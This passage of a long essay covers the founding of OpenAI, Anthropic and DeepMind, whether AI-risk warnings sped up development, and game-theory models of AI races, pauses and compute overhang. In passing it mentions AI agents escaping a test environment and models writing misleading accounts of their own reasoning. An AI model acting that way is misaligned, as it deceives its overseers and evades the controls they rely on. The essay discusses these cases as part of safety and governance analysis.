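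In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the released emails, sent Musk another warning, that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever replied to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right policy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". They understood the objection and changed their long-term plan, but nobody asked whether they should be building AI at all.

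Much of their fear was about who would control AI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes an email to Musk in which Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that he was "concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern, but told him in the same email that the structure he wanted could make him a dictator instead.

Musk gave a simpler account in April 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he testified that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that remark.

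Musk stood to gain from presenting himself as a disinterested founder. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had wanted total control and had "occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough", as Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) report in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*. The jury did not decide which account was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

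The emails are better evidence than either side's testimony, since the people writing them were not addressing a jury. They confirm that Musk feared Google, but give less support to his claim that he "came up with the idea", because Altman proposed the project and Musk's first answer was lukewarm.

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by interesting many people in AGI and helping DeepMind get funded. He added that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI and might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman's specific claims fit the record, but he was partly teasing a critic who considered OpenAI a disaster, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe of a man who built none of the systems. Yudkowsky blames Musk, and has written that AI researchers were beginning to cooperate before the launch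 of OpenAI turned the subject into a contest over who would own the technology.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei had known the arguments for a decade when he co-founded Anthropic. He was on the 2011 call in which Tallinn compared safety work to defusing a bomb. In 2016, while at Google, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field. He then joined OpenAI and helped lead work on its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

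Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He has said in interviews that the group believed models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, but that this alone would not make them safe. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own. Musk says they left because they had lost trust in Altman, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk is a poor witness because he had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and was in a legal dispute with Altman when he said this, but his explanation is compatible with Amodei's.

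In 2021, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million for developers who knew about the danger. Ten years earlier, he had reported that AI developers often didn't know about it.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who knew the warnings about advanced AI and early investors who had heard them. Fear of a rival played little part in DeepMind's founding. It played a large part in OpenAI's, because OpenAI was created to stop Google from developing advanced AI alone. Anthropic's founders wanted to improve on OpenAI, where they had built the leading models.

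### Would it have happened anyway?

Deep learning owed little to the people who worried about AI. Google set up its deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011, well before it bought DeepMind. In 2012, academic researchers in Toronto built the image-recognition system that convinced much of the field that deep learning worked. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Meanwhile, chips kept getting cheaper. With so many large companies working on the same methods, somebody would very probably have built powerful language models without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or OpenAI.

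It might have taken longer, however. If Thiel had said no in 2010, DeepMind could have spent years looking for money or folded. Without DeepMind inside Google, Altman and Musk would have had less reason to start a competitor. Google invented the transformer but was slow to release a public chatbot, and hurried only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Each company gave somebody a reason to found the next, so a few early introductions could have had large effects.

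According to Daniel Kokotajlo, as reported by Windows Central, Hassabis planned to build AGI first and use the lead to make it safe. Musk, Altman and Sutskever didn't trust him with that much power, in Kokotajlo's account, and wrecked the plan by starting OpenAI. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI seven years after its founding, so he did not see this happen. A single leading project might also have attracted other competitors anyway.

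Musk now accepts much of the criticism. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of an interview with *The Economist*, he says that creating OpenAI, from which Anthropic then split off, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which he had not intended. The admission is persuasive because it embarrasses him. His further claim that "all roads lead to acceleration" is less persuasive because it also excuses him for founding xAI.

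Another defence of the warnings is that they made the leading companies more careful than the companies that would otherwise have led. Some people in the field expected AGI to come from finance, or from a technology company that had never considered the danger. Instead, DeepMind and OpenAI both had technical safety teams by 2017. Those two and Anthropic also ranked highest on the Future of Life Institute's safety index, though their grades were mediocre. Musk's xAI received a failing grade.

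Knowing the risk at the start also doesn't guarantee careful behaviour later. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This is one person's account of a colleague, but she gave it under oath, and it concerns the sort of check that Altman had proposed in 2015.

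The net effect of warnings depends on how much sooner they make advanced AI arrive and how much more carefully they lead people to build it. Nobody has measured either. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would have been 20 per cent without the warnings, better-informed founders cut it by a fifth, to 16 per cent, and each year of lost preparation raises it by a tenth. If the warnings brought AI forward by two years, the risk would be 16 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 19.4 per cent, slightly lower than without them. With a third year lost, it would be about 21.3 per cent, slightly higher than without them.

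With these invented numbers, a difference of one year reverses the verdict. The value of a lost year is also uncertain, because it depends on whether anyone would have spent it on safety, and without warnings few people would have. The evidence is fairly strong that warnings helped start particular companies, but whether the world is safer or more dangerous as a result is only a guess.

### The race to the top

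Amodei has an answer to the charge that Anthropic made things worse, which he calls a "race to the top". He means that a company can push its competitors to behave better by setting an example that they have to follow. Written out as a defence of founding such a company, the argument needs five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one careful company takes part.
2. Researchers need the most capable models in order to learn how to make such models safe.
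3. A company can pay for those models by selling products, without losing its caution.
4. When it adopts a safer practice, its rivals will copy it, because staff, customers and governments will expect them to.
5. The improvement in everyone's behaviour outweighs the harm done by adding a strong competitor.

Anthropic's history supports the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. In the summer of 2022 it had a chatbot ready and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and the race began regardless. But even if nobody can prevent powerful AI, an extra competitor can still affect when it arrives.

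Researchers do need the most capable models, but this need is easy to exaggerate. Some problems, such as models writing misleading accounts of their own reasoning, appear only in advanced systems. However, outside groups such as METR test models they did not build. A researcher without a frontier model can often study a similar open-weight model a few months later, though by then the frontier model may be in use.

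Selling products has changed Anthropic's position. In 2023 the company said it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally avoided publishing work that would. By late 2026 it was one of the leading developers, which set the pace of that progress. Its income now depends on remaining one of them, though this doesn't prove that it has lost its caution.

There is good evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, although the British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time, so they might have written them anyway. Written policies are also easier to copy than restraint.

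The remaining harm comes from adding a competitor to the race. Companies copy each other's products as well as their safety policies, and they often act early for fear that a rival will act first. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model people could run on their own computers, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does" (email from the Musk trial, quoted in Willison 2026). Stability was a start-up that had just made its name by publishing an image generator. Altman added that such a release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". One small competitor was enough to make OpenAI want to publish sooner. Altman evidently thought new competitors mattered, whether his concern was safety or profit.

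In discussing military research, Bostrom points out that a country's secrets may leak faster as its lead grows. If so, inventing weapons more quickly does not lengthen the lead, and both sides reach the more destructive weapons sooner. He concludes that a country trying to keep its lead for as long as possible might advance as slowly as it can without losing it. An AI company that followed this advice would hold back whenever it was comfortably ahead. Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to slow their progress is closer to this advice than his original argument was. But a company seldom feels comfortably ahead when its rivals release new models within days of its own.

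Hassabis is one of the people whose behaviour the race to the top is supposed to improve. But in June 2026 he told an audience at Stanford that AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, and he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He competes with Anthropic, so he may not be the fairest judge of its influence.

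Amodei's argument works better as advice to an existing company than as a reason to found one. An existing company can set a good example without adding a competitor to the race, while a new one has to do enough good to make up for joining. Every founder can expect their own company to do that much good, even if most would not.

### Warning too early

A warning may also persuade people before there is anything to see. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released smaller versions first and the full model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had presented the delay partly as a trial of more cautious publishing, and it was a reasonable trial. But GPT-2 soon looked harmless, and critics still bring it up when a company calls a model too dangerous to release.

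If outreach had persuaded every company to stop work in 2019, the same thing might have happened on a larger scale. The companies would have lost time, seen no disaster, and been harder to persuade the next time. They could not easily have told whether the delay had prevented a disaster or there had been none to prevent.

Quiet years should reduce confidence in a warning, but by less than people tend to think. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a serious AI accident is 10 per cent, in line with the warning, or zero. The probability of five years without an accident is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, if the yearly chance is 10 per cent, and 100 per cent if it is zero. After five such years, her confidence in the warning should fall from 50 per cent to 0.59 ÷ 1.59, or about 37 per cent.

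If a theory predicts danger only from AI systems far more capable than today's, years without a catastrophe are hardly evidence against it. This reasoning is sound, but someone defending a wrong theory would say the same thing. People who give early warnings can guard against that suspicion by stating in advance which systems they don't expect to be dangerous, and what they expect to see before dangerous ones appear.

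How people receive a warning also depends on the reputation of the person giving it. The New Statesman's reviewer of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noted how dramatically he had changed his mind since the early 2000s and dismissed him as not a serious person. A change of mind doesn't show that the new view is wrong, but it gives hostile readers an easy reason to stop reading. Bostrom describes a related problem, which he calls a signaling hazard. If a subject attracts cranks, the capable academics it most needs may avoid it to protect their reputations.

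Waiting to warn builders also has drawbacks, because researchers need years to develop safety methods and a builder who first hears the argument during a crisis has little time to think about it. The case for speaking early is strongest when the aim is to prompt research and preparation, which are useful even if the danger comes late. It is weaker when the aim is to persuade people to make large sacrifices, which they will resent if nothing happens.

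### What to tell people

One way to judge a piece of information is to ask what a reckless reader and a careful reader could each do with it. The claim that whoever builds AGI first will control the future motivates the reckless reader without helping the careful one. People who defend computer networks need to know when a model can break into them, but Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to try it. A description of how AI agents escaped from a test environment, published after the developer has fixed the flaw, mostly helps the careful reader, who can check her own environment for the same flaw.

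Whether a warning speeds up AI development also depends on what the audience already knows. In 2010 so few investors took AGI seriously that DeepMind's founders crossed an ocean to find one. By late 2026 Anthropic's shares were on the stock market, and nobody at a leading laboratory needed a warning to learn that AI might be powerful. Outreach to those laboratories now carries little attention hazard. Outreach to a government that has money and computers but no AGI project may still carry substantial attention hazard, particularly if the speaker dwells on what a rival state could do with the technology.

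A warning should also give people something to do other than build AI. Altman could think of no way to stop AI, and the remaining option he considered was starting a company. The researchers Vael Gates interviewed wanted specific problems close to their own work, and a speaker who can suggest such problems has a better chance of getting alarmed listeners to do safety research.

Some information is hard to sort this way. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Legg and Amodei, published a method for training AI systems from human judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They meant it as safety research, since people often can't write down exactly what they want from a machine. The method gave careful developers a practical tool, and five years later OpenAI used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

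## Why a builder who accepts the risk may still go on

A builder can believe that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, wish that nobody would build it yet, and keep building it without being a hypocrite. A company that stops alone gives up the rewards of finishing first, and a catastrophe caused by a rival would still destroy it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps show when stopping makes sense.

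### A game with two builders

Suppose two builders each choose between racing and waiting. Winning the race alone is worth 10, sharing the rewards is worth 5 to each, and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe lowers each builder's payoff by 100. If both wait, they avoid the danger and get 5 each. If only one races, it causes a catastrophe with probability p. If both race, they hurry, which raises the probability by one percentage point.

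At p = 2 per cent, a builder that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. The table shows one builder's expected payoff in each case.

| The builder's choice | p = 2%, rival waits | p = 2%, rival races | p = 10%, rival waits | p = 10%, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | −2 | 5 | −10 |
| Race | 7.8 | 1.85 | −1 | −6.55 |

At 2 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both builders race and get 1.85 each, when they would have got 5 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10 per cent, waiting is better if the rival waits, but racing is still better if the rival races, because it yields −6.55 rather than −10. This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which each builder will wait if it is sure enough that the other will too.

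With these invented payoffs, a builder no longer wants to race against a rival that waits once it puts p above about 4.5 per cent, but it still needs assurance that the rival will wait. At a p of 5 per cent, it should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 88 per cent likely to do so. That threshold falls to 37 per cent at a p of 10 per cent, and to 15 per cent at a p of 20 per cent. Talking to a builder that already accepts the risk can therefore be worthwhile, because a builder that becomes more worried needs less assurance about its rival.

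Persuading only one of two rival builders may achieve nothing. If the first puts the risk at 10 per cent and the second puts it at 2, the second will race regardless. The first then expects to do better by racing too. An outsider could not tell from their behaviour which of them had believed the warning.

That result depends on the second racer adding only one point of risk. If the second racer added more than about 4.3 points, the worried builder should stop even if its rival carried on. So a builder needs to ask how much its own work adds to the overall danger from AI.

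*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, analyses a similar game. Two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A, the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is less than c. For example, if winning is worth 10 more than losing and x is 0.3, the dilemma disappears once c exceeds 2.

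In this model, if one country accelerates, both face the full danger. The other country adds no danger by accelerating too, so it always does better to do so. Abraham and colleagues also assume that someone is certain to build AGI and that both countries see the same risk. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND analysis, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

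*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* compares how bad a catastrophe would be with how good winning would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. A commenter pointed out that a person in charge might also hope that AI would save them from dying of old age, which would give them a reason not to wait that company accounts don't record. The author, a philosophy teacher, conceded that the heads of laboratories might well think like this.

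### Persuading all of them

With more than two builders, the number who must agree is itself a problem. If outreach has a 90 per cent chance of persuading each builder, independently of the others, its chance of persuading all of them is 59 per cent (0.9⁵) for five builders and 35 per cent for ten. To have a 90 per cent chance of persuading all five, a campaigner would need about a 98 per cent chance with each.

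In practice builders influence one another. If their opinions move together, the chance that all five agree rises above 59 per cent, but the chance that all five refuse also rises. The builders do not all have to agree if the one that refuses is too far behind to matter, or if a government can overrule it. Still, a method that works very well on individual companies can fail to stop a race.

### Cutting corners in a race

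A builder that races can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a contest between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

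A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own. The calculation is easiest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

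1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/µ.
3. It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/n.
4. The gain and the cost balance at s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams choose total safety.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team. At that level the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting corners to overtake it. At µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

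| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger rises with enmity and, in these cases, with the number of teams. It also rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capability, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that can see a rival just behind knows that cutting corners would change the result, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only when all the teams happen to be weak, which is unlikely if µ is large. If they know every team's capability, the winner is reckless whenever the two strongest are close. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, it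 can be safer for teams to know each other's capability than to know only their own. And when capability matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk as long as each knows only its own.

This does not justify keeping builders ignorant of the danger. In the model, knowledge of capabilities does the harm. Every team already knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, and teams that underestimated this would take even less care. Suppose they all believe that cutting safety is only four-fifths as dangerous as it really is. For five teams with e = 1 that know no team's capabilities, the same four steps then give a true risk of 85 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for teams that understand the danger. Unfortunately, a public demonstration of a powerful AI model can show both that the technology is dangerous and that a competitor is close.

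### Uncertain races and watchful rivals

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model has two states and a number m that sets how decisive a small lead is. Each state's k is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning is e^(mk) divided by the sum of that term for both states, where e is here the mathematical constant. A state whose k is 0.1 higher wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 88 per cent when m is 20.

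More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners gains little when the result is mostly luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that open knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are decisive. In their main example, the order changed at an m of about 6. Below that, open knowledge is safer, because the benefit of finding out that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of finding out that it is close. If the loser can also cause a disaster, every state takes less care, because its own precautions then protect it from only part of the danger.

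The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping the Americans would give up. Instead, American planners believed they were behind and sped up. By the time they discovered their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

There is another reason to prefer openness when builders can watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In pacing, firms that are level with each other slow down together when they reach the limit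 of what is safe. In between, firms facing the same danger may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and reacts. Armstrong and colleagues' result differs because the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that sees a close rival can only respond by taking more risk. Firms that choose repeatedly can use the same information to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain. Boasting about a new model might therefore increase the danger, while letting a rival inspect training runs under an agreement to slow down might reduce it.

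The size of the gap between competitors also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a state that is ahead and one that is behind. When the two are almost level, fear of the other's advantage tends to produce a race. When the gap is wider, a worried leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees its only chance, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion". The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The paper justifies this figure with AI Impacts' surveys and earlier ones, but none of them asked about the risk of racing.

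Some experimental evidence also suggests that competitors take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development. Some people kept choosing it even when the risk to themselves was high. The result comes from exploratory analyses, and the risk fell on the person who took it rather than on everyone, so it is at most weak evidence about AI companies.

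A leader could offer a laggard something in return for not taking such risks. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. The pact needs no outside enforcement, but when the prize for being first is large, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

The most detailed recent model is in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. It follows three companies from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common limit chosen to suit all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. Gan took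 the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so those two figures are illustrations rather than predictions.

Gan also asks why the companies race so fast. Each bears only part of the danger it creates, but on his figures this and ordinary impatience explain less than a tenth of the pressure to hurry. He attributes the rest to competition for commercial leadership, but he set the strength of that competition at whatever value would make the companies race at the speed he had assumed. The companies in his model all know that the risk is 75 per cent. Real companies that thought it was 5 per cent would also race, and anyone who fitted the model to their speed would mistake the effect of their ignorance for competition. Someone deciding whether to spend effort on persuasion or on agreements most needs to know which of the two is driving the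 race.

### The most optimistic builder

Even among builders that want to be careful, one can go ahead with something most of them think is wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that people who try to act responsibly are still likely to disagree about what is safe. If any one company can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides for all of them. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse.

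Suppose that a new training method is too dangerous to use, and that each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. With ten companies, the chance is 65 per cent. This can happen without anyone being greedy or stupid, and the danger grows with the number of companies even if their average judgement stays the same.

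A builder can correct for the curse by treating other people's caution as evidence. Suppose a company thinks a method is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, then runs a test that is right nine times out of ten. If the method passes, the company can be 90 per cent confident that it is safe. But if the company learns that the method failed an equally good test at a rival, its confidence should drop back to 50 per cent. If the method also failed at a second rival, its confidence should drop to 10 per cent.

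This is hard to do because companies seldom disclose which methods they were afraid to try, and a rival may have dropped a method only because it was expensive. Following the majority helps only if the majority is unbiased, which is doubtful when every company in it makes money by building AI. A builder that takes the curse seriously would therefore also ask people who have nothing to gain from the answer.

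### "Someone worse will do it"

Many builders defend their work by saying that if they stopped, somebody less careful would take their place. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing, who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Altman reasoned similarly in his 2015 email to Musk.

The argument that a careful company should join the race to keep a careless one from winning can be right. Suppose a careful company would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one would have a 20 per cent chance. If the careful company stays out, the careless one builds the AI and the risk is 20 per cent. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the average risk is 12.5 per cent. But joining also puts pressure on the other company. If both hurry, and their risks rise to 12 and 30 per cent, the average is 21 per cent, slightly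 worse than if the careful company had stayed out. Joining may also mean the AI is built sooner. If the careless company was three years behind, others could lose up to three years in which to prepare.

Whether a company replaces a worse one or just adds another competitor depends partly on what it uses up. Experienced researchers and advanced chips are limited, so a careful company that hires the researchers and buys the chips leaves fewer for its rivals. Money is less limited, and an investor can back several companies at once.

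The danger of the wrong side winning, which people who make this argument often stress, is a weaker reason to race than it sounds. In the two-builder game, the value of losing doesn't affect whether a builder should wait if its rival waits, because nobody loses when both wait. It does affect how confident the builder must be that its rival will wait. If losing were worth −20 instead of 0, a builder that put p at 10 per cent would have to be 68 per cent confident, rather than 37. Fear of the other side therefore makes verification more important, but it doesn't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

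A conditional commitment can test a builder's claim that it goes on only because others would do so anyway. If the claim is true, the builder loses little by promising to stop if the others stop too, provided it can check that they have. If it refuses to make such a promise, it probably has other reasons for building.

### The case for delay

In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts complained that people who feared AI would destroy the world had put great effort into making it safe and hardly any into not building it. They tended to dismiss not building it as impossible or extreme. Grace replied that societies often hold back from technologies that some people want, and that there are many ways to slow AI a little without stopping everybody. She also doubted that AI is a typical arms race, because if the winner is likely to die with everyone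 else, a selfish competitor who understands this has good reason not to race.

Her argument is strong against the view that delay isn't worth discussing. Whether a particular delay would reduce the risk also depends on how well people use the time, whether a less careful rival gains from it, and whether the work later catches up to where it would have been.

In the two-builder game, the value of waiting depends heavily on how well the builders use the time. Mutual waiting is worth 5 on the assumption that the danger then goes away. If both builders instead waited and then raced anyway, the wait would be worthwhile only if it cut p from 10 per cent to below about 4.7 per cent, removing more than half the risk. Otherwise, a builder would do better to race alone at once, with an expected result of −1.

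In Gan's model, each month of safety research makes AI of any given capability about 8 per cent less dangerous. At that rate, cutting p from 10 per cent to 4.7 would take about nine months. Gan chose the rate, rather than measuring it, to match another judgement in the AI Futures Project's scenario, that strict safety rules would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Kokotajlo's estimate of the value of an extra month at the critical moment is also a guess.

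Existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so pausing reduces the total risk only if researchers learn fast enough to offset that danger. Suppose the risk still to come is 40 per cent, and existing systems have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month. At Gan's rate of learning, a month's pause lowers the total to about 38 per cent. If researchers learn only a tenth as fast, the pause raises it to slightly above 40 per cent.

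*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a reason to expect delay to help. If developers move twice as fast, they replace each generation of AI in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their own work. This also suggests that extra time is more useful later, when the systems being studied resemble the dangerous ones. During a pause in 2015, for example, researchers would have had nothing like today's models to study.

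Delay can also do harm, because people who are ill now may die before AI can help them, as Goertzel objected in 2010. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team argues for an internationally coordinated halt but accepts that it would be difficult to implement, would postpone the benefits of AI, and would not be a complete strategy. The team thinks the necessary research might take decades. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably find that too long to wait.

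When a delay by one company fails, the most likely reason is that a rival gains from it. In Gan's model, when one of three companies adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under a common limit. A company that is ahead can pause without falling behind, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model it may stop until its competitor catches up. But the leading companies now release new AI models so close together that none of them seems to have a large enough lead to make a pause worthwhile.

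The problem is less severe for two reasons. A follower that learns by copying will slow down when the leader does, at least for a while. A rival that gains ground also isn't necessarily less careful, though a company that is asked to stop will be inclined to think so. Gan also describes an extreme case where every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also share the discoveries with everyone outside these companies.

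The remaining premise concerns a "compute overhang". If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they can train much larger models as soon as it ends, and progress may jump. In Gan's model, the computing power available for AI doubles every six months regardless of what the companies do, and a fourfold increase in research computing only doubles the speed of research. A company that halves the share of its computing power it spends on research therefore arrives only four months later, after 22 months instead of 18.

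A complete pause has the same effect. Suppose the companies stop for a year when they are halfway, with three months of work left at full speed. By the end of the year they have four times as much computing power and work twice as fast, so they finish in about a month and a half. The pause delays the result by about ten and a half months, but the last and most dangerous stage takes half as long, which leaves less time to notice that something is going wrong. In Gan's model, the danger of each new step in capability doesn't depend on how quickly companies take it, so the model probably understates the danger of an overhang.

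Whether an overhang builds up depends on what people agree to delay. Companies barred from training larger models would presumably order fewer chips, though they would still want many to serve their customers. A limit on chips would prevent most of the build-up, but it would need the cooperation of chip makers, cloud companies and several governments. Researchers would also keep having ideas during a pause, and no limit on hardware would stop them from using those ideas when the pause ended.

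## Scientists who were warned in other fields

Physicists and biologists have also asked rival researchers to hold back work they considered dangerous. Four of these appeals are useful comparisons for outreach to AI companies. They concerned nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, changes to human embryos, and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules.

### Leo Szilard and the uranium papers

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in the early 1930s, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. If a neutron hitting an atom released two more neutrons, these could hit other atoms, and the process would grow until it released an enormous amount of energy. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should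 share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the physicists' papers, reports that leading British physicists responded coolly. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

In January 1939 Szilard, then unemployed in New York, learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. He wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said the possibility was remote, perhaps 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard recounts the exchange in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. He adds that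 he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. In the latest survey, AI researchers gave a median of 10 per cent for extinction or something similar, and they are divided in much the same way.

The chance of a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Only two groups were doing the experiment needed to find out, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that some physicists in New York were worried about bombs, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, describing his work on uranium without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

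The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, and German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to hold the results back. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

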